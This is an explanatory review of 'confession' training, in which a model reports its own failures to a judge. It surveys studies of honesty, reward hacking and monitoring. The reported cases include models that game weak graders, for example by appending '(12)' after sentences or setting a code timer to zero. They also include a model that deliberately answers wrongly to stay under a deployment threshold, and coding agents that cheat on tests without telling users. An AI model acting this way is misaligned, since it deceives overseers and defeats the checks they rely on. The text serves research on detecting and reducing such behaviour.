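OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. The model answers as usual, and a system message then asks for a report with three parts:

1. All the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, including unstated ones.
2. An analysis of whether the answer met each of them.
3. Any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

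A separate judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained the report in 25% of cases and the answer in the rest.

For a prompt $x$, let the answer $y$ earn reward $R(x, y)$ and the report $e$ earn reward $H(x, y, e)$. Training uses $R$ to adjust only the answer and $H$ to adjust only the report. If the model cheated, admitting it can raise $H$ without lowering $R$. The model also gains nothing by choosing an answer because it is easy to report on, such as the deliberately wrong answers that increase a badly weighted joint reward. DCPO separates its two rewards in a similar way, but it requires an answer key, which the confession judge does not have.

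An experiment on smaller models shows why a shared reward can discourage admissions. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. An admission of failure normally follows a failed attempt, so it receives that attempt's low reward. This effect counted against admissions in all 517 relevant groups of responses that included both successes and failures. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, preventing this signal from affecting the admission raised the share of failures the model admitted by 19 percentage points on average.

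Rewarding the answer and the report separately doesn't make them fully independent, because both come from the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training the report could in theory make the answers worse. It proposes putting the reporting behaviour in a LoRA adapter that is turned off while the model answers, much as Kapoor and colleagues did for confidence.

### Why an honest report should earn more

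The judge can make mistakes, so the model might learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more for the answer. In its report, the model can then show exactly how it cheated, and the judge has to check only that claim. If the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more than a cover-up that works half the time.

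OpenAI tested this idea by using a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the sentence had 12 words. Its answers scored increasingly well with the weak judge but got worse according to a stronger evaluator. The reports improved over the same period, and by the end they disclosed nearly all the model's failures. They were also highly accurate when the answer did follow the instructions, so the model wasn't simply reporting failure every time.

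This is good evidence that training with a flawed judge can still produce honest reports, but the task suits the method, because even a weak judge has a good chance of counting the words in a sentence correctly once a report points to it. With a subtler failure, training could reward hiding it. For example, if the judge accepts 98% of reports that omit the failure, but understands and accepts only 90% of complicated admissions, omitting the failure earns more reward. The experiment also had no run that trained the answers without the reports, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from confession training.

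### How often the model admitted failures

The main evaluation used 12 kinds of test designed to make the model misbehave. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 11 of them the model confessed to at least half of its violations. One test, described by MIT Technology Review and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, required code that would solve a maths problem in nanoseconds, which is impossible. The model set the code's timer to zero and then explained this in its report.

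OpenAI's main result is an average rate of 4.4% for unconfessed violations. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If half of the answers broke the instructions, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If only a tenth did, it would have failed to confess 44% of them. A test in which the model rarely misbehaves therefore adds little to the average, even if the model never confesses.

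The five hallucination tests allow a closer look. DeepLearning.AI gives these shares of all answers:

| | Report admits a hallucination | Report does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to only 95.3%, so the figures below are approximate. The model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also wrongly reported one in about 21% of the answers that had none. Treated as a two-level confidence score, the reports have an AUROC of about 0.86, or between 0.82 and 0.87 depending on which categories the missing answers belong to. This matches many of the detectors described earlier, though the figure pools five tests and might be lower within each one.

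False confessions would matter more in ordinary use, where hallucinations are less common than in tests designed to cause them. If 5% of answers contained a hallucination, and the model made false confessions and missed hallucinations at the same rates as in the tests, only about one confession in five would be correct.

The effect of the training itself is less clear. ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as much more likely to confess than the default model, but its chart compares what the model admits in its answer with what it admits in its report. Any difference between the two combines the effect of asking for a report with the effect of training.

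Barak and colleagues give a better comparison, using a later and somewhat improved training run. They had another model sort reports from before and after training by how they dealt with the bad behaviour in each test. When the model had behaved well, training changed the reports little. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. Training therefore made the reports more useful, but the model may have become more thorough or decisive rather than more honest. To tell these apart, researchers would need a test in which the untrained model lies in its report.

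Results on one test got worse after training. The test's instructions included a warning that a score above 50% would stop the model's deployment, which gave the model a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. In most of the missed cases the researchers read, the model reported giving wrong answers but didn't report doing so to avoid the threshold. The reports may describe the model's actions more reliably than its reasons for them.

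### Failures the model knows about

Confessions are most useful when a model recognizes a failure but doesn't mention it. Current coding agents often do this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the tests conflicted with the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro each told the user about the conflict, at least in part, in about 60% of their cheating episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the conflict but didn't disclose it in 31%, compared with 19% for Qwen and 17% for DeepSeek.

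Training can create this gap between what a model represents and what it reports. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), RL sometimes led models to claim that a statement followed from a set of logical rules when it didn't. In these models, a probe fitted before RL could still distinguish statements that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow, so anyone using the probe would have had to reset the threshold.

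A second output format may do little by itself to improve disclosure. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a model on 100 logs in which a tool call was still pending. By default, the model's answer omitted this fact in 73 cases. In two versions that also required a structured record, the answer omitted it in 70 and 78 cases, and the record disclosed no more than the answer did. Telling the model to be honest reduced the omissions to 9. Some of the benefit of a confession may therefore come from asking directly for an honest account, which needs no training.

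But honesty that depends on prompting or earlier training may not survive further RL. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times with the same procedure, starting from a version that already admitted failures. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the hardware rounded numbers could move that share from 19% to 85%. By contrast, the use of a neutral phrase stayed almost perfectly consistent across runs when a clear rule determined when to use it. This suggests that rewarding reports directly could make them more stable, though the experiment didn't test confessions.

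Feng and colleagues also told the model, partway through a response, that its attempt had failed, but this did not make its admissions more consistent. Supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect, so the difficulty seems to have been in starting the report. Asking for a confession removes that difficulty because the model has to write something about its answer.

Admissions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to these traits in answer to 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of these admissions may be partly true, since any language model can invent a citation, but admissions still need to be checked.

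Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to chain-of-thought monitoring. A confession can work even when the model writes no chain of thought, but its fixed format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Because admitting a violation would then affect the training of later answers, the process could favour models that hide violations as well as those that stop committing them.

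### Errors the model does not recognize

A failure appears in an accurate report only if the model recognizes it and then admits it:

$$P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{failure}) = P(\text{recognized} \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{admitted} \mid \text{recognized})$$

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its shortcuts but only 30% of its factual errors, and admits 60% of what it recognizes. It then reports 54% of the shortcuts and 18% of the factual errors. Training it to admit everything it recognizes would raise these figures to 90% and 30%. The model would then be completely honest, but 70% of its factual errors would still go unreported.

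OpenAI's analysis fits this distinction. Almost all the violations the model didn't confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to confess honestly when it had misbehaved deliberately than when it had been confused. This is reassuring about deception, but it means the method is weakest on the errors that confidence estimation is meant to find.

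A simpler form of training shows the same limit. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 high-school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Each answer was followed by a question about whether it was true and an honest reply. To test the model, they gave it a secret objective and told it not to reveal it. Before training, the model always denied having one when asked directly. After training, its replies identified the cases with a secret objective with an F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely admitted to having one in at most 1% of cases.

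The model generalized impressively from 770 short examples, but its prompt contained the secret objective, so it didn't have to discover it. The planted errors were also on questions GPT-4.1 could probably answer correctly. The training therefore taught the model to disclose information it already had. It also trained the model to give wrong answers half the time on those questions, which makes it a poor way to improve factuality.

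The high admission rate on OpenAI's hallucination tests may be consistent with this limit. ML Safety Newsletter says the tests involved obscure knowledge, and a model may be able to detect that it is guessing about an obscure subject even when it can't detect whether a particular claim is false. A report of that uncertainty is a rough confidence estimate. Such reports would also explain the false admissions, since some guesses turn out to be right.

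Popular misconceptions and other self-consistent errors are harder, because the model gives no sign of doubt. Gemma accepted most of its own wrong trivia answers, so even a perfectly candid report would have left most of those errors out. Confession training may not help much, because the judge also works without an answer key. If the judge accepts the same false claim, it will reward a report that calls the answer accurate and may penalize one that expresses doubt.

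Users still need a confidence score for factual claims, because a confession can mention uncertainty but doesn't give them a numerical threshold to adjust. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports whether confession training made the model's stated confidence more or less accurate.
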